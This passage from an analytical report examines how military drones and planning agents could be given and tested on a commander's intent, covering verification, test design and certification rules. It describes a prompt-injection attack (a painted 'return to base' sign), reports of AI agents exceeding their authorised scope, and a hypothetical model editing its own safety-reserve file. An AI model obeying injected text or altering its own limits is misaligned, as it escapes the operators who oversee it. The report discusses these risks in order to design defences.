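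Nichols also cites task results from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. In all six attempts, one leading model completed a robotics task that would take a human 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He concludes that commanders should qualify agents task by task, as the military does with people. The same result also supports his critics, because an agent's success at a hard task is a poor guide to whether it can do an easier one. An examiner can assume that a pilot who flies well in a storm can also read a map, but an examiner of agents would have to test far more tasks, including some that seem too simple to fail.

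*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) goes further, predicting that AI will entirely control the decisive early engagements of future wars and that a military that keeps humans supervising it will lose. On this view, a clear statement of intent becomes more important as people have less time to intervene. The prediction depends on speed deciding the outcome and on AI that can do every kind of mental work as well as humans, which Lacey says does not yet exist. In the convoy example, the lawful flight ends 26 minutes before the report is due, so the commander gains little by removing a human check that takes one minute on the ground.

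Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, supports military use of AI to keep the United States competitive. He also warns that verifying that such models behave reliably and securely is hard, and that civilian versions sometimes fail at simpler jobs such as online shopping. One developer surveyed by Chen and colleagues said that "AI should never be put in direct control of a uav."

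Much of this dispute is about what someone has to verify. A model checker can explore every decision of a small BDI program, but nobody can do that for a language model with billions of parameters and unlimited possible inputs. If the language model only fills in a form before take-off, engineers can check the form without verifying the model itself. If it issues commands in flight, they need a check on every command, and a person has no chance to correct an order that is safe but pointless. The objection about verification is therefore much stronger against direct control than against translation.

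### Plausible inventions and unwanted initiative

A language model can invent a fact that looks like all the others. If it writes that the ford is 50 cm deep, the convoy commander cannot tell from the sentence whether the number came from the camera or an old map, or whether the model invented it. The form should record a source for every entry, and the reporting software should reject a depth without one.

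The model can also interpret an order too literally or too freely. "Inspect the bridge" can produce the 24 km flight that is no use to the convoy. But if the commander adds the purpose, the model might tell the drivers to leave at once by a faster road. That might serve the purpose but wreck an arrangement with a fuel depot that the order didn't mention. Human subordinates make both mistakes too, but they usually know that redirecting a convoy is not a reconnaissance pilot's job, whereas the agent needs a list of the tasks it may give itself.

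Language models receive orders and information in the same form, so a sentence in a report, document or photograph may influence them like an instruction. An enemy could exploit this, in an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, by painting "ALL AIRCRAFT RETURN TO BASE" on a board beside the ford. A BDI agent that records only `Ford1 usable`, `Ford1 unusable` or `Ford1 unknown` has no place to store that sentence. A builder can restrict a vision-language model in the same way, by having other software accept only those three answers from it. The board then cannot change the mission, although it could still confuse the model about the ford.

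Some agents have also exceeded their instructions without enemy interference. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests. Those agents worked on computer networks, so the incidents don't show how often an agent in charge of a vehicle would do the same, but they are a good reason not to rely on the model's instructions as the only limit. If the aircraft's model can edit the file that contains the 4 km reserve, it can lengthen the flight by reducing the reserve. The model should not be able to change the file or the guard that enforces it.

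### Checks, confirmation and smaller models

The most reliable arrangement for the aircraft uses the language model only before take-off. The model fills in a form from the commander's statement, and ordinary software rejects impossible entries and prompts for missing ones. A synthesis program or planner then computes the flight, including what to do if the bridge is down. At 05:12 the aircraft follows that plan, so strange output from the model can no longer affect it. However, the aircraft can respond only to events the specification covers.

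Policy checks can protect the airspace and the reserve even if the model's form is wrong, but they can't verify that it describes the job the commander wants, so the commander has to confirm it. If the same model writes both the form and the summary that the commander reads, the summary may repeat the commander's own words while the form contains something else. A simple template should instead generate the summary from the form. If the summary says "If the bridge is unusable, the aircraft flies home. It does not inspect the ford," a commander who wanted the ford inspected can correct the form in seconds.

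People also tend to approve what a computer proposes, especially after it has been right many times. Scale AI's own e-book lists this automation bias among the risks to manage, along with manipulation by an adversary and gradual changes in a model's performance, according to Newsroom America. People are more likely to read a confirmation properly if it contains only the three or four decisions specific to this flight than if it is a page of routine settings.

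Another common approach is for a unit to run small models on its own computers. This keeps orders away from outside companies and can work without a link. The unit can also keep the version it has tested, whereas a commercial service may change its model. But in the spacecraft tests, the small models recovered only 70 to 78 per cent of commands exactly before revision, and each still needed about 10 gigabytes of memory. An aircraft that can carry one can translate orders beyond radio range, but with many more mistakes.

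For the flight to the bridge, the larger model can do the difficult translation at headquarters, where the commander can still answer questions. A small model on board could then handle a narrower task, such as describing an unexpected obstacle in the ford for the report. It would not need authority to change the route, and the convoy commander would still learn about the lorry at 05:24, when the aircraft comes back into range.

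## Testing whether the machine has understood

A formal proof shows whether a controller meets its specification, and tests like OrbitTAMP's show whether software has filled in a form correctly. A commander also needs to know what the aircraft will do when an event makes the plan unworkable. Human subordinates often get this wrong too, so a fair test of a machine starts by measuring how well they do.

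### How often officers match their commanders

Lawrence Shattuck measured this in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from brigade and had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Each battalion's four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

Shattuck then gave each company commander two surprises. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still help achieve the battalion's objectives. In the other, it had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said how they expected each subordinate to respond, then compared that with the actual response.

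They found a match in 17 of 32 episodes. After studying his recordings of the company commanders reasoning aloud, Shattuck discounted six of the 17, leaving 11. In three of the six, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the expected answer by coincidence. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Holder gives the two results as 52 and 32 per cent, though 17 and 11 out of 32 are closer to 53 and 34.

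If the episodes were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for 17 of 32 would run from about 36 to 69 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each company commander contributed two episodes and each battalion commander judged eight. Even if a machine matched its commander in 24 of 32 episodes, its advantage over these officers could still be due to chance.

Stewart's more basic objection is that the battalion commanders apparently judged whether a response matched their own solution rather than whether it lay within their intent. The three responses "along the right lines" and any of the 15 that did not match may also have been acceptable, so the number of acceptable responses based on a correct reading of the situation could be anywhere from 11 to 29.

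Stewart also reviewed eight studies of this kind in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book. One of them, by Hone, Whitworth and Farmilo, proposed that the commander answer one question about a subordinate's orders: "Do these orders use the available forces to best serve my intent?" The question allows different solutions, although the word "best" may lead commanders to compare the orders with their own plan again. Nobody had tried the method when Stewart wrote the chapter.

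### A test with three verdicts

Shattuck's procedure needs only small changes to suit a machine:

1. The commander writes the order and the intent. The machine receives them with the stored data it would have in service.
2. Someone independent of the developer writes a surprise that defeats the plan but leaves the purpose achievable.
3. The commander writes down the response he or she would prefer.
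4. The machine responds, in simulation or in flight, and the testers save its logs.
5. The commander and several independent officers separately judge the response as the same, different but acceptable, or outside the intent. Nobody tells them whether it came from a machine or a person.

Suppose the surprise is the destroyed bridge, the order requires a reserve of 3 km, and the commander would prefer the aircraft to go on to the ford without asking.

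| Response | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the ford, flies home round the village (34 km) | Same | It is what the commander wrote down |
| Flies 2 km back to ask, then inspects the ford and goes round the village (about 36.4 km) | Different but acceptable | It keeps every limit, and the convoy commander hears about the bridge at 05:14 |
| Flies home from the bridge (24 km) | Outside the intent | It keeps every limit but leaves the convoy without a crossing |

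The second flight would fail a test that accepted only the commander's own solution, and the third would pass a test that checked only the limits.

The surprises should include early success, as Shattuck's did. If the bridge is sound, the aircraft finishes its inspection at 05:12 with 28 km of range left. It may be acceptable for the aircraft to look at the ford as a fallback, but scouting the road beyond the river may go too far. The testers also need flights on which nothing goes wrong, because an aircraft that changes its plan at every opportunity could do well on surprises and still be a nuisance in service.

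Human operators and a simple program with a list of branches should face the same surprises as the machine. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that the surprises were easy.

Human judges will disagree, even on pass-or-fail questions. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four trained military planners graded the same 190 points in planning documents written by language models, marking each one pass or fail. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 of the points.

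Officers judging intent choose among three verdicts and may agree even less. An odd number of judges helps, and the testers should publish how the judges split on each case, because a case that divides experienced officers may reveal a fault in the order instead of the machine. The planners agreed less on items where a "pass" meant that the document contained a mistake, so the testers should word every question so that "yes" is the good answer.

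Agreement alone can also be misleading evidence of understanding. In one scenario of an Australian study that Stewart reviews, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another but not with their superior. If three copies of a language model all choose the same flight, their agreement is even weaker evidence, because they share the same training.

### The right flight for the wrong reason

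An aircraft could also match the commander's intent by coincidence, as in Shattuck's three cases. Suppose the camera software detects no bridge at (0,12) and concludes that the aircraft is in the wrong place. The aircraft flies on to the nearest crossing, a ford, misidentifies it as Bridge1, photographs it and returns around the village. Its track is exactly the one the commander wanted, but it reports that Bridge1 is usable, so the convoy drives to a ruined bridge.

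*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests how software agents adapt when their surroundings change. An agent can complete the task by exploiting a loophole, but the grader does not count this as a genuine fix for the change.

Testers can compare the aircraft's report and logs with its track. A BDI agent's log contains the belief that triggered its plan. A language model's explanation is weaker evidence, because the model generates it like any other text and it may not describe what led to the action. A better check is to change the surprise slightly. If the bridge is standing but has a hole in the deck, an aircraft that has understood the purpose still goes on to the ford, while one that first reached the ford through a navigation error probably does not.

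Failures also need to be diagnosed. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for finding where an agent went wrong, has separate categories for misunderstanding the user's intent, departing from a correct plan, and lacking information. Any of the three could produce the 24 km flight. The software may have misread the goal as getting a picture of the bridge, it may have planned to visit the ford but skipped that step, or the order may not have specified whether it could go there without asking. In the last case, the commander has to change the order, because retraining the software would not fix the problem.

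The company commanders who failed to match their superiors also suggest what to look for.

| What some company commanders did | Equivalent fault in the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Made no reference to the intent statement | Checks only whether "inspect the bridge" is complete |
| Kept to their task when an event nearby endangered the wider purpose | Flies on to the bridge after hearing that the convoy has been cancelled |
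| Waited for more information before acting | Circles the ruined bridge until its reserve forces it home |
| Tried to move a unit without enough time | Sets off for a second ford that is out of range |
| Had a different definition of a term such as "delay" | Treats a ford as "usable" because the water is shallow near the bank |

### What a back brief can catch

*I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me* (Crissman, 2022) describes how the US military links the commander's intent to a confirmation brief, in which subordinates show that they have understood the order, and to a back brief. Crissman, a retired major general, does not measure the effect of these checks.

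Shattuck's experiment suggests that the back brief has limits. All 16 company commanders had briefed their orders back before the surprises, yet 15 of the 32 responses still failed to match the commander's intent. The experiment had no group that skipped the back brief, so it cannot show how much the briefs helped. But the briefs covered the plan, and the surprises were events that made the plan unsuitable.

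For the aircraft, a back brief can reveal a wrong place or deadline, a missing limit, or a goal the software has interpreted too narrowly. It will not reveal that the camera confuses a damaged bridge with an undamaged one, and it cannot guarantee that the software will follow the plan it displayed.

That last failure seems common among language-model agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of tasks that agents had handled badly. It counted 763 reports of an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan already agreed with the user, and 117 of an agent proposing an unexpected plan. A back brief is good at catching bad plans but does little about later departures. The counts are not failure rates, because satisfied users rarely write in, and people may not report a bad plan if they corrected it in time.

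A back brief is more useful if the commander asks about surprises, such as a blocked ford or a convoy that leaves early. The answer should come from running the flight software on that case in simulation, because a language model that writes a sensible answer may not be the program that chooses the route.

Another possibility is to quiz the machine. In a multinational headquarters experiment described in Stewart's review, more than 100 staff members judged whether statements about the commander's intent were true or false. They were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did better, mainly because they recognised more of the false statements. Participants from countries where English is not the main language did worse but were just as confident, which is a reason not to rely on confidence instead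 of a test.

For the aircraft, one false statement might be "The commander will be satisfied with pictures of a ruined bridge." A tester can put hundreds of such statements to a language model in minutes. But Stewart points out that understanding an intent is not enough to produce a suitable course of action, and that people can produce one without fully understanding the intent. The quiz can therefore help testers reject a system early with little effort, but passing it is a poor reason for approval.

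### A Dutch tool and its platoon commanders

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, built a back brief into a planning tool. They had in mind a future system that tries out many courses of action in a simulator and needs to know which results the commander would prefer. At present, someone has to program the intent by hand. Their tool instead does the following:

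1. It finds the relevant information in an intent that the commander has written freely.
2. It shows the commander a visual representation of that information as a back brief.
3. It produces a measure of effectiveness, a score that a computer can calculate for each course of action.

Schadd and colleagues also proposed a numerical measure of how well a machine has understood an intent. They then asked platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade what they thought of the results. The commanders were pleasantly surprised by the level of understanding and valued the feedback.

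This is useful evidence that officers would accept such a tool, and a back brief helps only if commanders read it. But the commanders may have been surprised only because they expected very little. Their favourable opinion also doesn't show that the score would lead a planner to the right choice.

Suppose the tool turns the commander's intent for the aircraft into a score that counts the crossings inspected by 06:00 and breaks ties in favour of the shorter flight. The screen would correctly show the bridge, the ford and the deadline. But the 30 km flight over the village and the 34 km flight round it both inspect two crossings, so the planner would pick the shorter one, which is illegal. Testers could find such an error by having commanders rank a dozen plans without seeing the scores, then comparing their rankings with the order the scores produce. The same commanders could judge what the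 planner does after a surprise.

### What tests of language models have found

*MA-Bench* is the most relevant recent test because it covers mission analysis, the part of military planning in which a staff works out the problem before anyone proposes a solution. For each of ten invented crises, 20 language models each read a packet of ten to twelve documents and wrote a planning brief. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

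The best model got 62 per cent of the requirements right. The table shows how often the models, taken together, included something a good brief should contain.

| Where the answer was | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several facts | 49% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

At least 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. The models scored 72 per cent on limits, but only 38 per cent on the decisions the commander would face later and 31 per cent on the information needed for those decisions. "What if the bridge is unusable?" belongs to this weak area, so a unit that relies on a model to raise that question should test whether it does. Giving the models more time to reason changed their scores only slightly and not always for the better.

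No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so 62 per cent could be better or worse than a typical headquarters would score. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which builds military planning agents and so is not neutral. The researchers have released the documents, grades and code, so others can check the result.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested a case closer to the ruined bridge. In their example, a user asks an agent to retry payments that time out. The records show that the first attempt has usually gone through, so an agent that only follows the instruction charges customers twice. The test has 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements the agent can discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The opening instruction covers at most two of them.

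Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with incomplete instructions than with complete ones. Allowing up to four submissions, with feedback on the consequences of mistakes, did not close the gap. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed helped, but they still did worse than with complete instructions. Most failures came from poor use of evidence. Some agents never opened the record that would have settled the matter, and others fixed the reported case without finding the general rule.

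An aircraft can discover the state of the bridge this way, but it has to ask about the reserve before take-off. Liu and colleagues mention other benchmarks in which the user knows every requirement and the agent can ask for any that are missing. A military version could take complete orders, delete one essential entry from half of them, and count both the gaps the software misses and the needless questions it asks. The needless questions matter because a system that asks about everything would miss no gaps, but operators would soon stop answering.

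*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested replanning more directly. Agents solved problems by combining functions from a set of more than 4,000, some of which suddenly stopped working. A solution always remained, but the agents struggled to form backup plans and carry them out. Newer models may do better. All these tests took place on computers, where searching for another plan does not use up a vehicle's range.

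### How many clean runs are enough

Even a system that passes every test may fail occasionally. If it fails with probability p on each independent run, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent, testers need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 299 runs with no response outside the intent.

| Result of the test | Failure rate it rules out with 95 per cent confidence |
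|---|---|
| 32 runs, no failures | About 9% or more |
| 299 runs, no failures | 1% or more |
| 473 runs, one failure | 1% or more |
| 2,995 runs, no failures | 0.1% or more |

A perfect score in an experiment the size of Shattuck's would therefore still be compatible with a failure on one flight in twelve. The testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they continue after each failure until the figures look good.

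Independent tests are hard to design. Running a deterministic planner 299 times on the same destroyed bridge amounts to one test. With a language model, whose answers vary, the repeats measure only how reliably it handles that bridge. Suppose the testers write 30 orders with ten surprises each, and results within an order have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 runs carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, which could rule out only a failure rate above roughly 5 per cent. The surprises must also resemble those the aircraft will meet in service, and nobody has a complete list of those.

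Flying 299 34-minute missions would take almost 170 hours, so most runs have to be simulations, with enough real flights to check the camera and the radio. If three officers each spend five minutes judging every run, they will need about 75 working hours in total.

A language model could do some of the judging. The model that graded *MA-Bench* matched the planners' majority view on 78 per cent of the points that had one, but on only 64 per cent of those about the most serious mistakes. Officers should therefore review every response that might be outside the intent, and a random sample of those the model has passed.

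The 299 clean runs are evidence only about the version that the testers ran, so they no longer apply if the supplier replaces the language model or an engineer changes the planner. The unit can repeat the old surprises on the changed system to find new faults, but it also needs fresh surprises, because the developers may have tuned the system to pass the old ones.

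## Why formal intent rarely reached fielded systems

Even after an aircraft tests well, an armed force has to approve it and put it into service. Operators of the uncrewed systems now in service give them steering commands, routes, search areas and targets, but usually not the purpose behind these instructions.

### What operators give the machines in service

In 2017 the U.S. Army published an article by CERDEC, its research centre for mission command technology, that describes three levels of autonomy. In "command by directive", one person controls one machine, typically with a joystick. In "command by plan", people supply an objective and waypoints, and software works out how to reach them. In "command by intent", the machine receives only an objective, such as patrolling and securing an area, and works out the rest. CERDEC placed most robots and software of the time at the lowest level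 and gave no date for reaching the highest.

Hepworth and colleagues write that remote control is still the main military use of robots, but they cite a source from 2016. The war in Ukraine provides more recent evidence. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties and mentions that they let soldiers strike remotely. An army can evidently achieve a lot with machines that have no record of their purpose.

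| What people give the machine | Example in service | What the machine works out |
|---|---|---|
| Steering commands | Bomb-disposal robots and most small attack drones in Ukraine | How to stay stable |
| Waypoints | Small reconnaissance and survey drones | How to hold the course |
| An area and a search pattern | Underwater vehicles that look for mines | How to follow the pattern in a current |
| One target | Ukrainian drones that lock on before jamming cuts the link | The last part of the approach |
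| A class of target | Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars | Which radar to attack, and when |

Plays would fit between the search area and the target, but operators have used them mainly in trials.

The Harpy has the most freedom of these systems, yet it would keep looking for radars even if its commander had cancelled the raid it was meant to support. An older system, the Aegis combat system on US warships, comes closest to an exception. Crews enter "doctrine statements", rules that determine which incoming aircraft and missiles the system may engage automatically, and under what conditions. These statements put the captain's wishes in a form that software can execute, but they connect conditions to actions, as the aircraft's AIRSPACE and RESERVE rules do, and leave out the reason for defending the ship in that way. Armed forces keep many details of such systems secret, so a real exception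 may exist.

Planning agents in headquarters now draft courses of action for a commander to choose from, which fulfills one part of CERDEC's 2017 vision. Progress toward command by intent is harder to judge. CERDEC's example, "patrol and secure an area", is a task, and swarms in DARPA's 2021 exercise could already patrol an area when an operator called up that play. By CERDEC's own definition, trials have therefore come close to the highest level, but without the part of intent that would lead a system to send the reconnaissance aircraft to the ford.

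### Seven explanations

In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a military command for autonomous and robotic systems, so lack of interest in autonomy does not explain why formal intent rarely reached fielded systems. Evidence from researchers and users supports seven more specific explanations, but it rarely includes a statement from a buyer who considered formal intent and turned it down.

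**Writing formal intent may have taken too much work.** At the rates Benjamin Grosof estimated for DARPA, the aircraft's four policies and three rules about crossings would cost between $700 and $70,000. However, an engineer could reuse most of them on later flights, and the German editor for battle management language had already replaced typing with menus. The idea that this work kept formal intent out of service is an inference, and it is more plausible for a whole army's rules than for one aircraft's.

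The best-documented explanation is that the standards served simulations. Heffner and Gupton found no clear need for intent among the simulations that were the standard's main users, and a standards committee has little reason to finish a feature that its most active users don't need.

**The data models changed.** Schade and Hieb's grammar took its vocabulary from the JC3IEDM, which the nations behind it later replaced with a new model, and C2SIM has its own core ontology. Keeping the grammar would have meant matching its words to the new definitions. That is a serious burden for a coalition with many systems, but it can't have stopped the builder of a single aircraft, who needs about a dozen verbs.

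A lack of buyers does not explain why formal intent rarely reached fielded systems, because the aircraft programmes worked with objectives, plays and commands. Even if every one of them had ended in a large order, the squadrons would have received better plays but no formal statement of purpose. Naval Air Systems Command also took over the software from one of these programmes, CODE, which ended in 2019.

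**The vehicles are too simple to use a purpose.** A purpose can change a flight only if the machine can detect that the plan has failed and has another useful action available. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft had a range of 30 km instead of 40 km. With 4 km in reserve, it could fly the 24 km to the bridge and back, but not the 34 km by way of the ford. Information about the convoy would then change only its report. Many small drones are similarly limited because they make short flights towards one target. This explanation is an inference from the drones' capabilities, and it does not apply to large aircraft that stay up for many hours.

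**Simpler substitutes were good enough.** Large aircraft have crews on the ground who know the purpose and can change the plan by radio. Jamming in Ukraine is a hard test of this explanation, because a purpose stored on the drone should be most valuable where the operator's link keeps failing. Both sides responded with drones that lock on to a chosen target and drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. These remedies leave the decision with a person and need no formal order. The civilian developers whom Chen and colleagues surveyed similarly said they did not use language models because existing methods already met the need. No procurement record confirms that armies compared these remedies with formal intent, but this explanation fits more of the evidence than the others.

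**Commanders leave too much unsaid.** In Klein's study, few of the officers' statements gave a higher-level goal. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force general, regards poor communication between commanders and subordinates as the main historical weakness of mission command, because the standard order expresses intent only in general terms.

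Hinote's remedy is for commanders to train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations, instead of using a formal language, and send copies to subordinates at the start of a war. The algorithms would hold the commander's preferences in far more detail than an order does, and subordinates could still use them after the link fails. But he expects the algorithms to go wrong in places, and wants subordinates to notice when they depart from the intent and correct them without stopping the fight. To do that, subordinates must know the intent from some other source, so they would still need a written purpose to check the algorithm against.

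### What approval requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets US policy for armed systems and excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore can't be the reason an aircraft that only takes pictures has no formal intent. Such an aircraft still needs clearance to fly and permission to use the airspace, however, and both are easier to get if its route is predictable.

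The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The system must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise this judgment earlier, when they choose the weapon, place, time and target type, without approving each shot, provided that those who use the system understand how it will behave.

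Approval has several parts:

1. Three senior officials review the design before formal development. They check, among other things, that engagements will stay within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend.
2. Developers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
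3. Lawyers review the weapon against domestic and international law.
4. Senior officials review it again before fielding, including the training and the interface.
5. The armed service monitors it in use and tests later changes.

Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits must break off or get more input from an operator. Out of radio range, it can only break off. For the use of force, the directive therefore sets in advance the answer to a question that the commander of the reconnaissance aircraft must answer for each flight.

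Some supervised defences against incoming weapons don't need the senior reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Systems that engage only targets an operator has selected are also exempt, so a developer in a hurry has a good reason to keep target selection with the operator. The public record doesn't show how often this has shaped a design.

The directive mentions commander's intent in its definition of an "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version already contained this wording, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Investigators can therefore compare a weapon's results with the commander's intent, although nothing requires the weapon to receive that intent in any form.

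### Why open-ended adaptation is hard to certify

The 2023 text calls for extra tests of each new or revised "operating state" (a status of the system), and possibly of the whole system if the transitions between states change. A machine with eight states has 8 × 7 = 56 possible transitions, and a ninth state adds 16 more. Testers can handle that many, but an agent that invents its own tasks has no complete list of states to test. The builder can reduce the problem by treating "carry out an approved task" as one state with fixed limits, but then has to show that the limits hold for every task.

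The wording of the original approval also affects whether a new review is needed. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new senior review if it takes the weapon outside what officials approved. If similar rules applied to the reconnaissance aircraft, approval for "inspecting bridges" would not include the ford, but approval for "finding crossings" would. The broader approval would give the aircraft the freedom the convoy needs, but testers would have to cover fords, ferries and anything else that might count as a crossing.

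Test ranges cannot reproduce some conditions. Hinote's examples include a wave of hypersonic weapons and the full electronic interference of a major war. Developers have to train and test for these in simulation, so the first live use will bring surprises. He thinks these surprises call for preparation but should not prevent deployment, since people also meet surprises in their first battle. A certifying official might reply that years of experience with people give some idea of how they react.

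The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still called the update pending in late July, so the details above come from the 2023 text and may since have changed. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

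The memorandum favours faster adoption, but it also requires military AI to be robust and controllable. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance even outside its intended operating conditions, and a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct as needed. The aircraft can show robustness at the ruined bridge by going on to the ford. Nobody can correct it there, so the commander has to exercise control through limits set before take-off.

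Allied rules use similar ideas, and none calls for a machine-readable statement of purpose. The United Kingdom's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021, call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. Most allies are also bound by Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

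### Command instead of control

"Meaningful human control" has long been the usual phrase for what people should keep when weapons become autonomous, but it has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues find four common elements: operators with enough training and information, a real chance to intervene, a predictable and well-tested system, and a framework of accountability. They argue that the idea suits a supervisor watching a machine, and that armed forces should replace it with "meaningful human command", under which a machine acts on its own within the commander's intent.

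They argue that war differs from other settings because an enemy will attack the radio link on which supervision depends, and a force that waits for a person to check each action loses the speed the machine was meant to provide. Armies already handle the same problem with human subordinates by delegating within limits. The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, proposed "advance control directives", which are closer to written rules and resemble the instructions patients leave for their doctors in case they can't speak for themselves. FORD-OK, the aircraft's advance permission to inspect another crossing, is a small example.

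Hepworth and colleagues then ask which principles of mission command a machine can meet. Their first table includes four "Yes and No" answers from Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, and they revise all four.

| Principle | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set limits |
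| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |

Trust stays at "no" because a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't trust the commander in return. The "yes" for risk is qualified, since software can calculate that the ford leaves 6 km of range, but only a person can accept losing the aircraft if that isn't enough.

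The new verdicts come from an invented story. An uncrewed ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital, under orders to put concealment before speed and to notify the commander if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves partway along. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative. The story is a good illustration of what they want, but they chose its ending, so it can't show that a real vehicle would judge as well. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured, or even defined, a machine's understanding, so the "yes" for shared understanding looks premature.

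Critics of autonomous weapons object that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an act that nobody chose or could predict. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always decide to develop, approve and deploy a machine, so a chain of responsibility exists, and that the whole unit can be held to account under existing military rules. They concede that predicting every action may be impossible, so they would shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences, certify it within set bounds, and have commanders train with it until they know its limits.

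The reply establishes that someone can be held responsible. It is less convincing on whether this is fair, because the commander may have had no way to foresee a particular failure. Pigeau and McCann's worry about responsibility without full authority also applies. Bounds help most with this problem. If the commander knows that the aircraft will never enter the closed airspace or use its last 4 km of range, the commander can more easily answer for its exact choice among the remaining flights. In the evacuation story, the vehicle relaxes a constraint when it loses contact, which weakens that protection. Its commander would need to have specified which constraints could be relaxed.

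Control and command are closer in meaning than the proposal suggests. Hepworth and colleagues accept that control need not mean steering, and their version of command includes limits, tests and reports. The two differ in practice when the communications link fails and the machine reaches the limit of what it is permitted to do. It must then stop under a strict reading of control, but under command it may continue if the intent supports that.

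### Checking a claim that a system understands intent

Developers say a system "understands commander's intent" when it does anything from following a spoken instruction to changing its plan in flight. A buyer can learn most by comparing two runs that are identical except that one order gives the task and its purpose, and the other gives only the task. If the system behaves the same way in both, it didn't use the purpose.

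| Question for the developer | Convincing answer for the reconnaissance aircraft |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the commander enter? | The convoy's need, the deadline and the limits, with no instruction to visit the ford |
| What happens if testers delete the purpose? | The flight shrinks from 34 km to 24 km |
| Who had prepared for the surprise? | Nobody had written a branch for it, though general knowledge about crossings was on board |
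| Can the purpose also stop the machine? | The aircraft turns back when it hears that the convoy is cancelled |
| Which limits can the machine relax? | Only those the commander has named, and never the airspace closure |
| What does it do without a link? | It follows a rule that the commander approved before take-off |
| What did people do during the demonstration? | A log lists every approval, correction and restart |
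| How often did it fail, and compared with what? | The developer reports all runs, beside the results of human operators and a simple list of branches |
| Who judged the responses? | Officers independent of the developer, who didn't know which responses came from a machine |
| Is this the version in service? | The armed force has approved the same software for the same kind of mission |
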